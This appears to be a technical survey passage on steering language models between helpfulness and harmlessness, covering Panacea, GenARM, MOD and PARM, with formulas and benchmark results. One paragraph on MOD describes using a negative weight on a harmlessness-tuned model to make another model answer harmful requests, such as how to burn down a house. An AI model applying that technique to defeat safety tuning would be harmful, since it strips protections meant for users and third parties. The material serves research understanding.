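$$W(w) = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} + s\,\big(w_1\, u_9 v_9^{\top} + w_2\, u_{10} v_{10}^{\top}\big)$$

Training sets the first eight singular values, which stay the same for every w. The last two are the preference weights multiplied by a learned scale s that differs from matrix to matrix. If s = 0.001 and w = (0.8, 0.2), these two values are 0.0008 and 0.0002. To switch to another w, an operator overwrites only these two values in each adapted matrix. The adapter for the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in the earlier example has 81,929 trainable parameters.

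The scale is needed because the shared singular values mostly fall between 0.01 and 0.00001, while a preference weight can be as large as 1. Without scaling, the preference terms would dominate the shared ones. Zhong and colleagues tried replacing s with fixed numbers from 1 down to 0.00001, and every choice gave a much worse front. No single value works for all the matrices because the right size differs between them.

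The formula also reveals how close Panacea is to Rewarded Soups. Since the weights sum to 1,

$$W(w) = w_1\, W(1,0) + w_2\, W(0,1)$$

Every Panacea model therefore lies on a straight line between its two vertex models, so a weighted average of those two would reproduce it exactly. Unlike methods that train only the two ends, Panacea trains points all along the line, and its ends share eight of their components in each matrix.

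Training starts with the shared singular values and the scales at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of data and draw a random w.
2. Write w into every adapted matrix.
3. Compute the objective for each quality and combine them according to w.
4. Update **U**, **V**, the shared singular values and the scales.

The procedure works with RLHF, DPO or supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Zhong and colleagues sample the vertices (1, 0) and (0, 1) more often than other weights to make each preference-specific pair of columns serve its own objective. RLHF training on the roughly 14,000 prompts of BeaverTails took about three hours on eight GPUs.

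### The theorem and its two assumptions

Zhong and colleagues' theorem on recovering the entire Pareto front holds "for almost every preference" and covers both weighted sums and the Tchebycheff function. It assumes enough capacity to reach the maximum for every w and a policy space that contains every distribution over responses. They call both assumptions easy to satisfy, but the second, taken literally, is false for any adapter. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion three-token responses, and setting all their probabilities freely would take about as many parameters, while a rank-8 adapter has 20 million.

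The theorem needs much less than this. The second assumption only allows policies to be blended, which fills in hollows in the front. Zhong and colleagues adapted this step from Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023). *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* also proved that, without this blending, weighted sums generally miss some of the balanced solutions when small linear networks lack the capacity to fit every task at once. Hu, Xian and colleagues tried 100,000 random weightings of three tasks in predicting forces in a robot arm. The solutions bunched near the corners and along some edges of the front, leaving much of the middle empty. Choosing at random between two networks removed this limitation.

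A language model doesn't need a second network for this. Blending refusal with compliance mostly requires adjusting the probabilities of the first few words, which an adapter seems well able to do.

One step of the proof needs correcting because it assumes that a blended policy's score is exactly the average of the two original policies' scores. This is true for mean rewards. With a KL penalty, the blend scores at least the average, so the conclusion still follows. Under the DPO objective, a blend of probabilities can score below the average, so the argument has to average log probabilities instead.

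The capacity assumption is harder to accept because it requires one set of parameters to be optimal for every w. In the two-parameter example that Xie and colleagues used against Rewarded Soups, the best models for different weights lie on a curve rather than a straight line. A large network has many parameter settings that behave alike, so some line may come close to the best model for every weight, but nothing guarantees that such a line exists or that training will find it. Zhong and colleagues concede that some problems may not suit their low-rank design.

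A model can also be optimal for almost every preference vector without covering the whole Pareto front. In the earlier example of a refusal at (0, 10), a full answer at (10, 0) and a partial answer at (4, 4), a model that switches from refusing to complying at equal weights is optimal for every w but reaches only the two ends of the front.

The KL penalty restores the intermediate points, but only over a very narrow range of weights if its coefficient is small, and Panacea's is 0.02. With these scores, and a reference model equally likely to refuse or comply, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the odds from even to about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the full answer. A model can therefore satisfy the theorem and still change abruptly between refusing and answering as the weight changes.

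### Weighted sums and the Tchebycheff function

With the weighted Tchebycheff function, training works on whichever objective has the largest weighted shortfall. If J is the mean score on an objective and z is an ideal score that no model exceeds, the problem is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{i}\; w_i\,\big(J_i(\theta) - z_i\big)$$

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that under mild conditions the weighted shortfalls end up equal. At w = (0.8, 0.2), helpfulness then falls a quarter as far short of its ideal as harmlessness does. In a weighted sum, the same w makes one point of helpfulness count as much as four points of harmlessness, and where the model ends up depends on the shape of the front.

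The first of the function's two drawbacks is that it depends only on the worst objective. Suppose the ideal scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are (10, 10), the weights are equal, and the choice is between answers at (6, 5) and (9, 5). Harmlessness has the larger shortfall in both, so they tie, although the second answer is more helpful and equally harmless. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that in multi-objective reinforcement learning the function may return policies that are only weakly Pareto optimal. The preprint of Zhong and colleagues stated the supporting lemma for Pareto optimal solutions, and the published version corrects this to weakly Pareto optimal ones.

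The second drawback is slow training. Whenever a different objective becomes the worst, the direction of improvement changes abruptly, and the model can zigzag. For convex problems, a tenfold gain in precision can take 100 times as many steps, compared with ten times as many for a smooth function. Lin, Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the sharp maximum of the shortfalls with a smooth approximation,

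$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - J_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

which approaches the original function as μ shrinks. Chen and Kwok's Pareto Merging uses this version.

In RLHF, the ideal z would be the highest reward a response can earn, which is hard to know, so Zhong and colleagues found the Tchebycheff function better suited to DPO, where the ideal is simply zero. They compared it with weighted sums by the share of held-out comparisons that each DPO-trained model ranked correctly on each objective:

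| Hypervolume after DPO | Llama-1 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Panacea, weighted sum | 0.322 | 0.337 |
| Panacea, Tchebycheff | 0.317 | 0.334 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.319 | 0.318 |

The weighted sum did slightly better than the Tchebycheff version on both models, and on Llama-1 the Tchebycheff version fell just below Rewarded Soups. If the front has no hollows, as the theorem implies, the Tchebycheff function can't reach any points that the weighted sum misses, so we would expect small differences like these.

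### Results on BeaverTails

The main experiments used RLHF with weighted sums on two 7-billion-parameter models from Meta, Llama-1 and Llama-2. Zhong and colleagues took the base versions and taught them only to follow instructions, because models with extensive safety training are hard to steer towards hazardous requests. They tested eleven preference vectors, spaced 0.1 apart:

| Model and method | HV | MIP | Sparsity | Spacing |
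|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, Rewarded Soups | 517 | 11.26 | 7,393 | 330 |
| Llama-1, Panacea | 915 | 14.27 | 2,759 | 207 |
| Llama-2, Rewarded Soups | 519 | 8.59 | 890 | 90 |
| Llama-2, Panacea | 840 | 14.68 | 5,333 | 276 |

Panacea's hypervolume was 77% higher on Llama-1 and 62% higher on Llama-2, where its lead held across three random seeds. Its answers also followed the preference weights. When asked how cars get stolen, the Llama-1 model refused with all the weight on harmlessness and listed methods with all the weight on helpfulness.

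The last two columns measure how evenly the solutions are spread, and lower values are meant to indicate a more even spread. Sparsity is the mean squared distance between neighbouring solutions, and spacing is how much the distance from each solution to its nearest neighbour varies. On Llama-2, Rewarded Soups has lower values for both. But neither measure distinguishes an even spread from a tight cluster, and a model that ignored w would score zero on both. Since Rewarded Soups also has a much smaller hypervolume here, its low values may mean only that its solutions lie close together. In a follow-up with conciseness as a third objective, most of its solutions clustered in one corner.

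The size of Panacea's lead also depends on how Zhong and colleagues implemented Rewarded Soups, the competing method. Its experts have the same **U**, **Σ** and **V** form as Panacea, and to merge two experts they average each of the three matrices separately before multiplying them. At equal weights, each expert's own update then enters at one eighth of its strength, instead of the one half that averaging the finished updates would give. The rest of the merged update consists of products that mix factors from different experts. This hardly matters if the experts' factors stay similar during training, but if they diverge, it handicaps Rewarded Soups at the intermediate weights where Panacea is meant to excel.

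On Llama-1, Zhong and colleagues also trained eleven separate models, one for each preference vector. Researchers usually treat such models as the upper limit, since each uses a whole adapter for a single w. But Panacea produced a better and smoother front, and Zhong and colleagues suggest this may be because learning one objective helps with the others. Navon and colleagues saw the same pattern in their small networks. Panacea could not have produced a better front if all eleven models had reached the best their adapters allowed, so the result also indicates that ordinary RLHF left at least some of them short of that optimum. Zhong and colleagues show this comparison only as a plot, without a hypervolume for the eleven models.

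All these figures date from 2024 and come from 7-billion-parameter models, and later methods report beating Panacea in their own tests.

### Ten objectives

A method that trains once should help most when there are many objectives, because the number of weight vectors to cover grows quickly as objectives are added. Zhong and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to ten objectives, each a style of answering, such as humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, formal or concise. They generated the training data by having the model answer 50,000 instructions in each style, then used supervised fine-tuning to train Panacea to reproduce those answers. They scored each objective by how well the trained model predicted unseen answers in that style.

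With ten objectives, Panacea reached a hypervolume of 0.12 over 715 preference vectors, compared with 0.01 for Rewarded Soups. Zhong and colleagues describe this as an order-of-magnitude advantage that grows with the number of objectives. A ten-dimensional volume multiplies ten lengths together, so small differences in length compound. If both volumes were ten-dimensional cubes, a twelvefold gap would mean sides about 28% longer. The same calculation gives 20% for three objectives, 28% for four and 33% for five. By this rough measure, Panacea keeps an advantage per objective as objectives are added, but that advantage does not keep growing.

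It is also unclear how much this test reveals about blending. A model trained to predict answers in several styles does best by picking one style at random for each answer, with probabilities equal to the weights, so it can score highly without combining styles in any single answer. The samples suggest that Panacea does combine them at least sometimes. With half the weight on humour and half on helpfulness, Zhong and colleagues' model made jokes while adding the numbers from 1 to 10 and still got the correct answer, 55.

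### Where the adapter acts and what it learns first

Panacea adapts both the attention layers, which move information between words, and the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. In an ablation, Zhong and colleagues found that adapting only the attention layers, only the feed-forward layers or only the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting everything, while adapting only the last ten layers was clearly worse. They adapted all the layers for the extra capacity.

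Training snapshots show that the model learned harmlessness quickly and helpfulness later, before the front widened in both directions. This fits Bai and colleagues' observation that refusing is the easier skill. Zhong and colleagues suggest that sampling preference weights according to how quickly each objective is being learned might speed up training.

They also multiplied the preference vector by 8, far outside the range used in training. Panacea still wrote readable answers that matched the weights, while Rewarded Soups produced gibberish when its update was enlarged by the same factor. The two changes are not equivalent, because the factor enlarges the entire update in Rewarded Soups but only the two or three preference terms in each of Panacea's matrices, leaving the shared terms unchanged.

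Panacea has no way to determine which w a user wants. Since changing w takes almost no computation, Zhong and colleagues propose that users try several settings and keep the one they like best.

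## GenARM: reward models that guide a frozen model token by token

Panacea and the merging methods change the parameters of the model that answers the user. Few groups can afford to train a model with 65 billion parameters, and they would have to repeat the training for each new base model. Guided decoding leaves the language model frozen and uses a separate reward model to adjust the probabilities of each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. GenARM, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, uses a reward model designed for this purpose.

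### Scoring an unfinished response

An ordinary reward model scores finished responses, but guided decoding needs a score for each possible next token. In principle, the token scores can be derived from the response scores. The exact solution to KL-regularized RLHF gives the ideal probability of every finished response, and adding up the probabilities of all responses that share a beginning gives the ideal probability of that beginning. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the number of terms in this sum grows exponentially with length, so it soon becomes impossible to compute.

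ARGS, a method from 2024, avoids the sum by scoring the unfinished text directly with the reward model. Rashid and colleagues prove that this score can be anything, because the training loss involves only finished responses. In their example, a reward model gives every fragment a score of zero and the finished response its correct score. This model fits the training data perfectly but doesn't influence the text until the last token. In tests by Xu and colleagues, ARGS often produced gibberish as responses got longer.

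Another method, Transfer-Q, generates a continuation for each of ten candidate tokens and scores the results. When Xu and colleagues tested it with a 7-billion-parameter language model and a reward model of the same size, it took 130.5 seconds to produce 128 tokens, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS. The continuations were only 20 tokens long, so the reward model was usually still scoring incomplete responses.

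Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on partial responses, labelling the beginning of a preferred response as preferred too. On Reddit summaries, this raised the mean reward to 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS. On HH-RLHF dialogues, the gain from −0.97 to −0.88 was within the margin of error. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains the reward model to score a partial response by its best possible completion. It also notes that earlier methods need a separate pass through the reward model for each candidate token.

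### The autoregressive reward model

An autoregressive reward model (ARM) is a language model whose log probabilities serve as rewards. If ρ is its probability for the next token and y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t, the reward for a response is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \rho(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each token contributes its own term, and one pass through the ARM gives that term for every token in the vocabulary.

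Training needs only the usual comparisons between finished responses. Xu and colleagues put the sum into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ARM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta_r \log \rho(y^{+} \mid x) - \beta_r \log \rho(y^{-} \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This is the DPO loss without the reference model. The constant β_r sets how far apart the two responses' log probabilities must be to represent a given strength of preference. At 0.05, the value Xu and colleagues used on HH-RLHF, a gap of 20 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the first response.

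The ARM avoids arbitrary fragment scores because its probabilities have to sum to 1. The relative probabilities of all finished responses therefore determine the probability of every beginning, and so of every next token. In practice, the comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the ARM has to generalize to the rest.

To obtain the decoding rule, we put this reward into the exact solution from RLHF, with the frozen model π_base as the reference policy. The exponential of a sum of logarithms is a product, so the solution splits into one factor per token:

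$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \prod_t \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \rho(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

GenARM uses these factors to choose each token:

$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \rho(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

A smaller β strengthens the guidance. Xu and colleagues used β = 1 on HH-RLHF. Since the Bradley-Terry reward is β_r times the ARM's sum, that setting corresponds to an ordinary KL coefficient of 0.05.

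In comparisons on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM won 65% of its matches against ARGS and lost 26%. Against a model tuned directly with DPO, it won 48% and lost 45%, so the two were about equal. GenARM generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds, slightly faster than ARGS and about 18 times as fast as Transfer-Q.

### What the expressiveness theorem guarantees

The decoding rule approximates the exact solution because it rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once over all finished responses. Suppose the base model and the ARM both give "Sure" and "Sorry" a probability of 0.5 as the first token. "Sure" has two equally likely continuations and "Sorry" has only one. With β = 1, each "Sure" response has a weight of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and the "Sorry" response has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The exact solution begins with "Sure" a third of the time, but GenARM's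 rule begins with it half the time. The ARM scores the "Sorry" response higher than either "Sure" response, but the difference appears only at the second token, after the rule has chosen the first.

Xu and colleagues prove that an ARM can still steer a frozen model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model could produce under KL-regularized RLHF. If the ARM's next-token probabilities are proportional to (π*/π_base)^β, where π* is the target policy, the decoding rule multiplies π_base by π*/π_base and returns π*.

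The theorem shows that a suitable ARM exists, but not that training will find it. The pairwise loss fits the probabilities of whole responses to people's preferences. In the example above, an ARM that did this perfectly would still start with "Sure" too often. The ideal ARM also depends on the base model, so the ideal ARM for a small model may not be ideal for a larger one.

### Two objectives at a single token

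For helpfulness and harmlessness, Xu and colleagues train one ARM on each set of labels. At decoding time, the user's weights become exponents:

$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \rho_1(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_1/\beta}\; \rho_2(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_2/\beta}$$

Suppose a user asks something risky and the first token can only be "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the helpfulness ARM 0.8 and 0.2, and the harmlessness ARM 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 1, the rule gives:

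| w | Product for "Sure" | Product for "Sorry" | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.86 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.17 | 0.4 × √(0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.17 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.14 |

Moving 0.1 of the weight from harmlessness to helpfulness multiplies the odds of "Sure" by about 1.43, whatever the starting weights. Halving β to 0.5 doubles the exponents, and the three probabilities become 0.96, 0.40 and 0.02.

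The ARMs also act on every token after the first, so a response that opens with "Sure" can still turn towards something lawful. The equal-weights row therefore need not describe a model that complies fully half the time and refuses the other half. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A model tuned only for helpfulness suggests using the president's profile photo, and one tuned only for harmlessness rejects the idea outright. With equal coefficients, GenARM advises against impersonation and suggests a parody account instead.

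### Multi-objective decoding with fully tuned models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, had already combined models at the level of token probabilities. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), tunes a complete language model for each objective and multiplies the results:

$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_1}\; \pi_2(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_2}$$

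This formula has no separate base model because each tuned model already includes it. If π₁ and π₂ are exact RLHF solutions for their own rewards, each is the reference policy times an exponential of its reward. The weights sum to 1, so for whole responses the product contains the reference policy exactly once, multiplied by an exponential of the weighted sum of the rewards. This is the exact solution of multi-objective RLHF for w, and it requires no further training. MOD applies the formula one token at a time, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may hurt performance.

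MOD needs the same number of tuned models as Rewarded Soups, but it combines their outputs instead of their parameters. Shi and colleagues showed the difference by flipping the signs of two sets of attention parameters in the last two layers of one model. The flips cancel out, so the model behaves exactly as before, but averaging its parameters with those of another model gives much worse results. MOD is unaffected because it uses only the models' output probabilities.

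On HH-RLHF prompts, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, MOD's weighted score from the reward models was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for Rewarded Soups. MOD, which combines model outputs, scored higher at seven of the ten mixed preference vectors tested. The other three gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4, and at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) Rewarded Soups scored 1.27 and MOD scored 1.19.

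MOD also works with negative weights, which makes misuse easy. Shi and colleagues set the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness to 5 and −4, which rewards harm. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 at (1, 0) to −14.88. The model fluently answered a question about burning down a house, while Rewarded Soups only repeated the word "Start". Anyone who has a model tuned for harmlessness and can read its token probabilities can therefore use it to make another model more harmful.

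### Small models guiding larger ones

MOD's basic form requires tuning models as large as the one the user wants to run. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) describes a cheaper approach that tunes only a small model. At each token, the method takes the difference between the log probabilities of the small model after and before tuning, and adds it to those of a large untuned model. Shi and colleagues extended this to several objectives:

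$$\tilde{\pi} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{large}} \cdot \frac{\pi_1^{\,w_1}\, \pi_2^{\,w_2}}{\pi_{\mathrm{small}}}$$

Here π₁ and π₂ are tuned versions of π_small. The fraction isolates what tuning changed, and the large model supplies the rest.

An ARM learns to replace this fraction directly, so GenARM doesn't have to run the untuned small model. But an ARM can alter the large model's output even before it has learned any preferences. If tuning changes nothing, the fraction equals 1 and the large model's output stays the same, whereas an ARM starts training as an ordinary language model that already assigns different probabilities to different tokens. In the one-token example, using a copy of the base model with no preference training as the ARM would raise the probability of "Sure" from 0.60 to 0.69 at β = 1.

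Xu and colleagues used Tülu 2, a family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, to test how well a small ARM guides larger models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter ARM and applied it to all three. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the guided 13-billion-parameter model nearly matched a version tuned with DPO. At 70 billion parameters, guidance recovered more than 70% of the improvement from DPO tuning without training the large model.

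All these methods multiply probabilities for the same token, so the models need the same vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction for proxy-tuning by converting each model's token predictions into byte predictions. A tuned and an untuned OLMo 2 model, each with a billion parameters, could then improve Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different vocabulary. The operator still needs access to the large model's output probabilities, which many commercial services provide only in part, if at all. The proxy-tuning paper adapted its method to GPT-3.5 using only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step.

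### Helpfulness and harmlessness on Alpaca

To test the trade-off, Xu and colleagues trained two ARMs from Alpaca-7B on a 10,000-example subset of PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 compared the guided model's answers to 500 prompts with the unguided model's, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The score was the share of wins plus half the share of ties, so 0.5 means no improvement.

GenARM's front was better than that of Rewarded Soups, whose experts Xu and colleagues trained with DPO, and about as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. The same two ARMs also guided Alpaca-65B, producing a separate front. Xu and colleagues did not compare other methods on this model because they lacked the resources to train one of that size. The test shows that the small ARMs can steer the large model, but not how close they come to the best trade-offs available to it.

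As the exponent on the helpfulness ARM rose from 0 to 1 in this experiment, the exponent on the harmlessness ARM fell from 5 to 0, so the coefficients were not ordinary preference weights. The midpoint used exponents of 0.5 and 2.5, equivalent to w = (0.17, 0.83) with β = 1/3. In the one-token example, those exponents would cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.50 to about 0.01. Xu and colleagues presumably boosted the harmlessness ARM because it had too little effect otherwise. Equal weights would therefore not have given a user an even balance without some tuning of the scale.

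### One model per objective, each trained alone

Lin and colleagues identify two limits of GenARM. One is the computation needed to run a reward model for every objective at every token. With two 7-billion-parameter ARMs and a base model of the same size, each token requires passes through three models. Smaller ARMs need less computation. In the paper's timings, three ARMs with 1.1 billion parameters each guided a 7-billion-parameter model through 512 tokens in 48.4 seconds, compared with 39.0 seconds for a single ARM of that size and 59.0 seconds for the version of MOD that uses small models. Each extra ARM added nearly five seconds, so at that rate ten objectives would take about twice as long as one.

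The other limit is that each ARM trains without any information about the others. Lin and colleagues argue that this can make their rewards conflict when combined, and in their tests GenARM's answers followed the requested weights poorly. Separate training would do no harm if every model were perfect, because the weighted sum of their rewards would also be correct. Shi and colleagues prove a related result for MOD. With β = 1, the combined policy's shortfall is at most 2e^C · L, where C limits how far the tuned models move from the reference policy and L is the largest error in the log probability of any response. But L covers the whole response, so an error of 0.01 per token can add up to 5 over 500 tokens.

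Differences in scale between the ARMs can also distort the balance. If the harmlessness ARM in the one-token example gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, it would still rank the two words the same way, but at equal weights "Sure" would fall from 0.50 to 0.23. GenARM's training doesn't correct for this, because it never combines the two ARMs under a given w. Lin and colleagues' PARM and the later *UniARM* (2026) keep the ARM's reward and decoding rule but train a single model for all the objectives.

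## PARM: one reward model conditioned on the preference weights

PARM (preference-aware autoregressive reward model) is a single ARM that takes the preference vector w as an input. Lin and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. PARM learns to combine the objectives during training, whereas GenARM combines them only during decoding. The approach comes from Panacea, but PARM puts the adapter that depends on w in the reward model instead of the language model.

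### Training on random weights

Let ρ_w be the ARM's next-token distribution when its input is w, and let ℓᵢ be the usual ARM loss on comparisons labelled for objective i. With k objectives, PARM minimizes

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\ell_i(\rho_w)\Big]$$

where Θ stands for the adapter's parameters. This is the objective that Navon and colleagues used for their hypernetworks, with preference losses in place of classification losses. Training goes as follows:

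1. Freeze a pretrained language model and attach the adapter.
2. Draw a random w.
3. Compute the adapter's update for that w, which gives the ARM ρ_w.
4. For each objective, draw a batch of comparisons labelled for it and compute the ARM loss.
5. Multiply each loss by its weight and add up the results.
6. Adjust the adapter by gradient descent, then return to step 2 until the loss stops improving.

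Each training step trains one ARM on a helpfulness batch and a harmlessness batch, using the same w for both. Lin and colleagues draw w from the set of all preference vectors but do not give the distribution. They do not describe extra draws at the vertices like those Zhong and colleagues used for Panacea.

To answer a request, the operator picks w, computes the matching ARM once, and applies GenARM's decoding rule with a single reward factor:

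$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \rho_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

In the earlier one-token example, GenARM's two ARMs fixed the probability of "Sure" at 0.50 for equal weights. PARM's single ARM can learn a different probability for those weights. If it learns 0.3, the guided model outputs "Sure" 39% of the time with β = 1.

### How the loss settles a conflict between labels

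Consider a pair of responses whose labels disagree, because one response is more helpful and the other more harmless. Let g be the more helpful response's lead in log probability under ρ_w, multiplied by the constant β_r from the ARM loss. On average, this pair contributes

$$-\,w_1 \log \sigma(g) \;-\; w_2 \log \sigma(-g)$$

to the total. The first term falls as g rises and the second falls as g drops. The minimum is at σ(g) = w₁, or g = log(w₁/w₂). At equal weights the best lead is zero, so the ARM should favour neither response. At w = (0.8, 0.2) the best lead is about 1.39 for the more helpful one. If the labels agree, the two losses add up to the ordinary ARM loss whatever the weights are. The weights therefore change the target only on pairs where the objectives conflict.

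GenARM has no such target, so a difference in scale between its ARMs can skew the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. PARM's loss corrects for this because it trains the combined model directly.

But averaging losses gives a different result from averaging rewards. Suppose a full answer scores 1 point higher than a refusal on helpfulness and 7 points lower on harmlessness. With equal weights, the weighted average reward favours the refusal by 3 points, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the full answer a 5% chance of being preferred. PARM's loss averages the probabilities. People would prefer the full answer about 73% of the time on helpfulness and 0.1% on harmlessness, and the average of these, 37%, is the target. A large difference in harm therefore counts for less than it would in multi-objective RLHF, because the labels record only which response won, not by how much.

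Lin and colleagues describe each ρ_w as Pareto optimal because it minimizes a weighted sum of losses, which measure how well the ARM predicts the labels. With positive weights and perfect training, ρ_w is Pareto optimal with respect to those losses. But the fronts in their experiments plot the scores of the guided model's answers, and the theory doesn't guarantee that these scores are Pareto optimal.

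### PBLoRA: a small matrix between two thin ones

PARM needs a way for two numbers to control a model with billions of parameters. Its adapter, preference-aware bilinear low-rank adaptation (PBLoRA), inserts a small square matrix between LoRA's two thin ones:

$$\theta(w) = \theta_0 + s\,\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{W}(w)\,\mathbf{A}$$

Here θ₀ is a frozen matrix with n inputs and m outputs, and s is a fixed scale. The bold **W**(w) is r-by-r, unlike the full-size W in the formulas for LoRA and Panacea. **A** reduces the n inputs to r numbers, **W**(w) mixes them, and **B** expands the result to m outputs. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 8, **W**(w) has 64 entries and **A** and **B** have 65,536 between them, so generating **W**(w) from w is far easier than generating **A** and **B**.

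Objectives may have a lot in common, so Lin and colleagues split the adapter into a shared block and a preference-dependent block:

$$\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{W}(w)\,\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{B}_1\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{A}_1 + \mathbf{B}_2\mathbf{W}_2(w)\mathbf{A}_2$$

The shared block has rank r₁ and is the same for every w. The other has rank r₂, and a linear layer computes its middle matrix from the preference weights. For two objectives, this means

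$$\mathbf{W}_2(w) = w_1\mathbf{\Phi}_1 + w_2\mathbf{\Phi}_2$$

where **Φ**₁ and **Φ**₂ are learned matrices with r₂ rows and columns.

A rank-2 case shows what the middle matrix can do. Leave out the shared block and suppose that training has produced

$$\mathbf{\Phi}_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{\Phi}_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Call the two numbers from **A**₂ p and q. With all the weight on helpfulness, p multiplies the first column of **B**₂ and q the second. With all the weight on harmlessness, they swap places. At w = (0.8, 0.2), the middle matrix is

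$$\mathbf{W}_2(0.8,\,0.2) = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

so the first column gets 0.8p + 0.2q and the second 0.2p + 0.8q. At equal weights both columns get (p + q)/2. The update then ignores any difference between p and q, and its rank drops from 2 to 1. A diagonal middle matrix could strengthen or weaken each connection, but it could never swap them.

PBLoRA's update takes the same form as Panacea's when **W**₁ is diagonal and **W**₂(w) is diagonal with entries γw₁ and γw₂, where γ is a learned scale. If the whole middle matrix is the identity, PBLoRA becomes ordinary LoRA and ignores w.

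PBLoRA also has the same limitation as Panacea. The preference weights sum to 1 and enter linearly, so every ARM that PARM can produce lies on a straight line in parameter space between its two vertex ARMs. Training covers the whole line, but the ARMs at intermediate weights must stay on it, even if better parameters lie elsewhere.

For k objectives, the PBLoRA adapter has (m + n)(r₁ + r₂) + r₁² + k·r₂² parameters per m-by-n matrix. With two objectives, r₁ = r₂ = 4 and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it has 65,584 parameters, 48 more than a rank-8 LoRA adapter. GenARM's two rank-8 adapters have 131,072 in total. With ten objectives, PBLoRA would have 65,712 parameters and GenARM 655,360.

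### Is PBLoRA more expressive than LoRA?

Lin and colleagues use a theorem to argue that the middle matrix makes the adapter more expressive. Let **b**ᵢ be the columns of **B** and **a**ⱼ the rows of **A**, written as column vectors. The r² products **b**ᵢ**a**ⱼᵀ are full-size matrices of rank 1. By the theorem, if **B** and **A** both have rank r, these matrices are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

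The proof is short. Suppose some combination of them, with coefficients cᵢⱼ, is zero. Grouping the terms by column of **B** gives

$$\sum_{i} \mathbf{b}_i \Big(\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,\mathbf{a}_j^{\top}\Big) = 0$$

The columns **b**ᵢ are independent, so each bracket must be zero. The rows **a**ⱼ are independent too, so every coefficient must be zero. **BWA** can therefore combine r² independent matrices, while **BA** sums only the r matched products **b**ᵢ**a**ᵢᵀ. Lin and colleagues conclude that **BWA** ranges over a space with r times as many dimensions.

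This comparison treats **B** and **A** as fixed, but training adjusts both. The product **BW** has the same shape as **B**, so LoRA could learn it directly and produce the same update without the middle matrix **W**. LoRA and the bilinear form can both represent exactly the matrices of rank at most r.

An adapter with **B** and **A** frozen is much less expressive than LoRA. *LoRA-XS* (2024) describes such an adapter, which trains only the small matrix between them. In *Initialization using Update Approximation is a Silver Bullet*, Ponkshe, Singhal and colleagues (2024) show that it can learn only updates built from the existing columns of **B** and rows of **A**, while LoRA can learn any update of rank r or less. They attribute LoRA-XS's weaker results to this restriction. At rank 32 on Mistral-7B, LoRA-XS solved 54.3% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 61.9%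 for LoRA, though it trained only 0.23 million parameters instead of 83.88 million.

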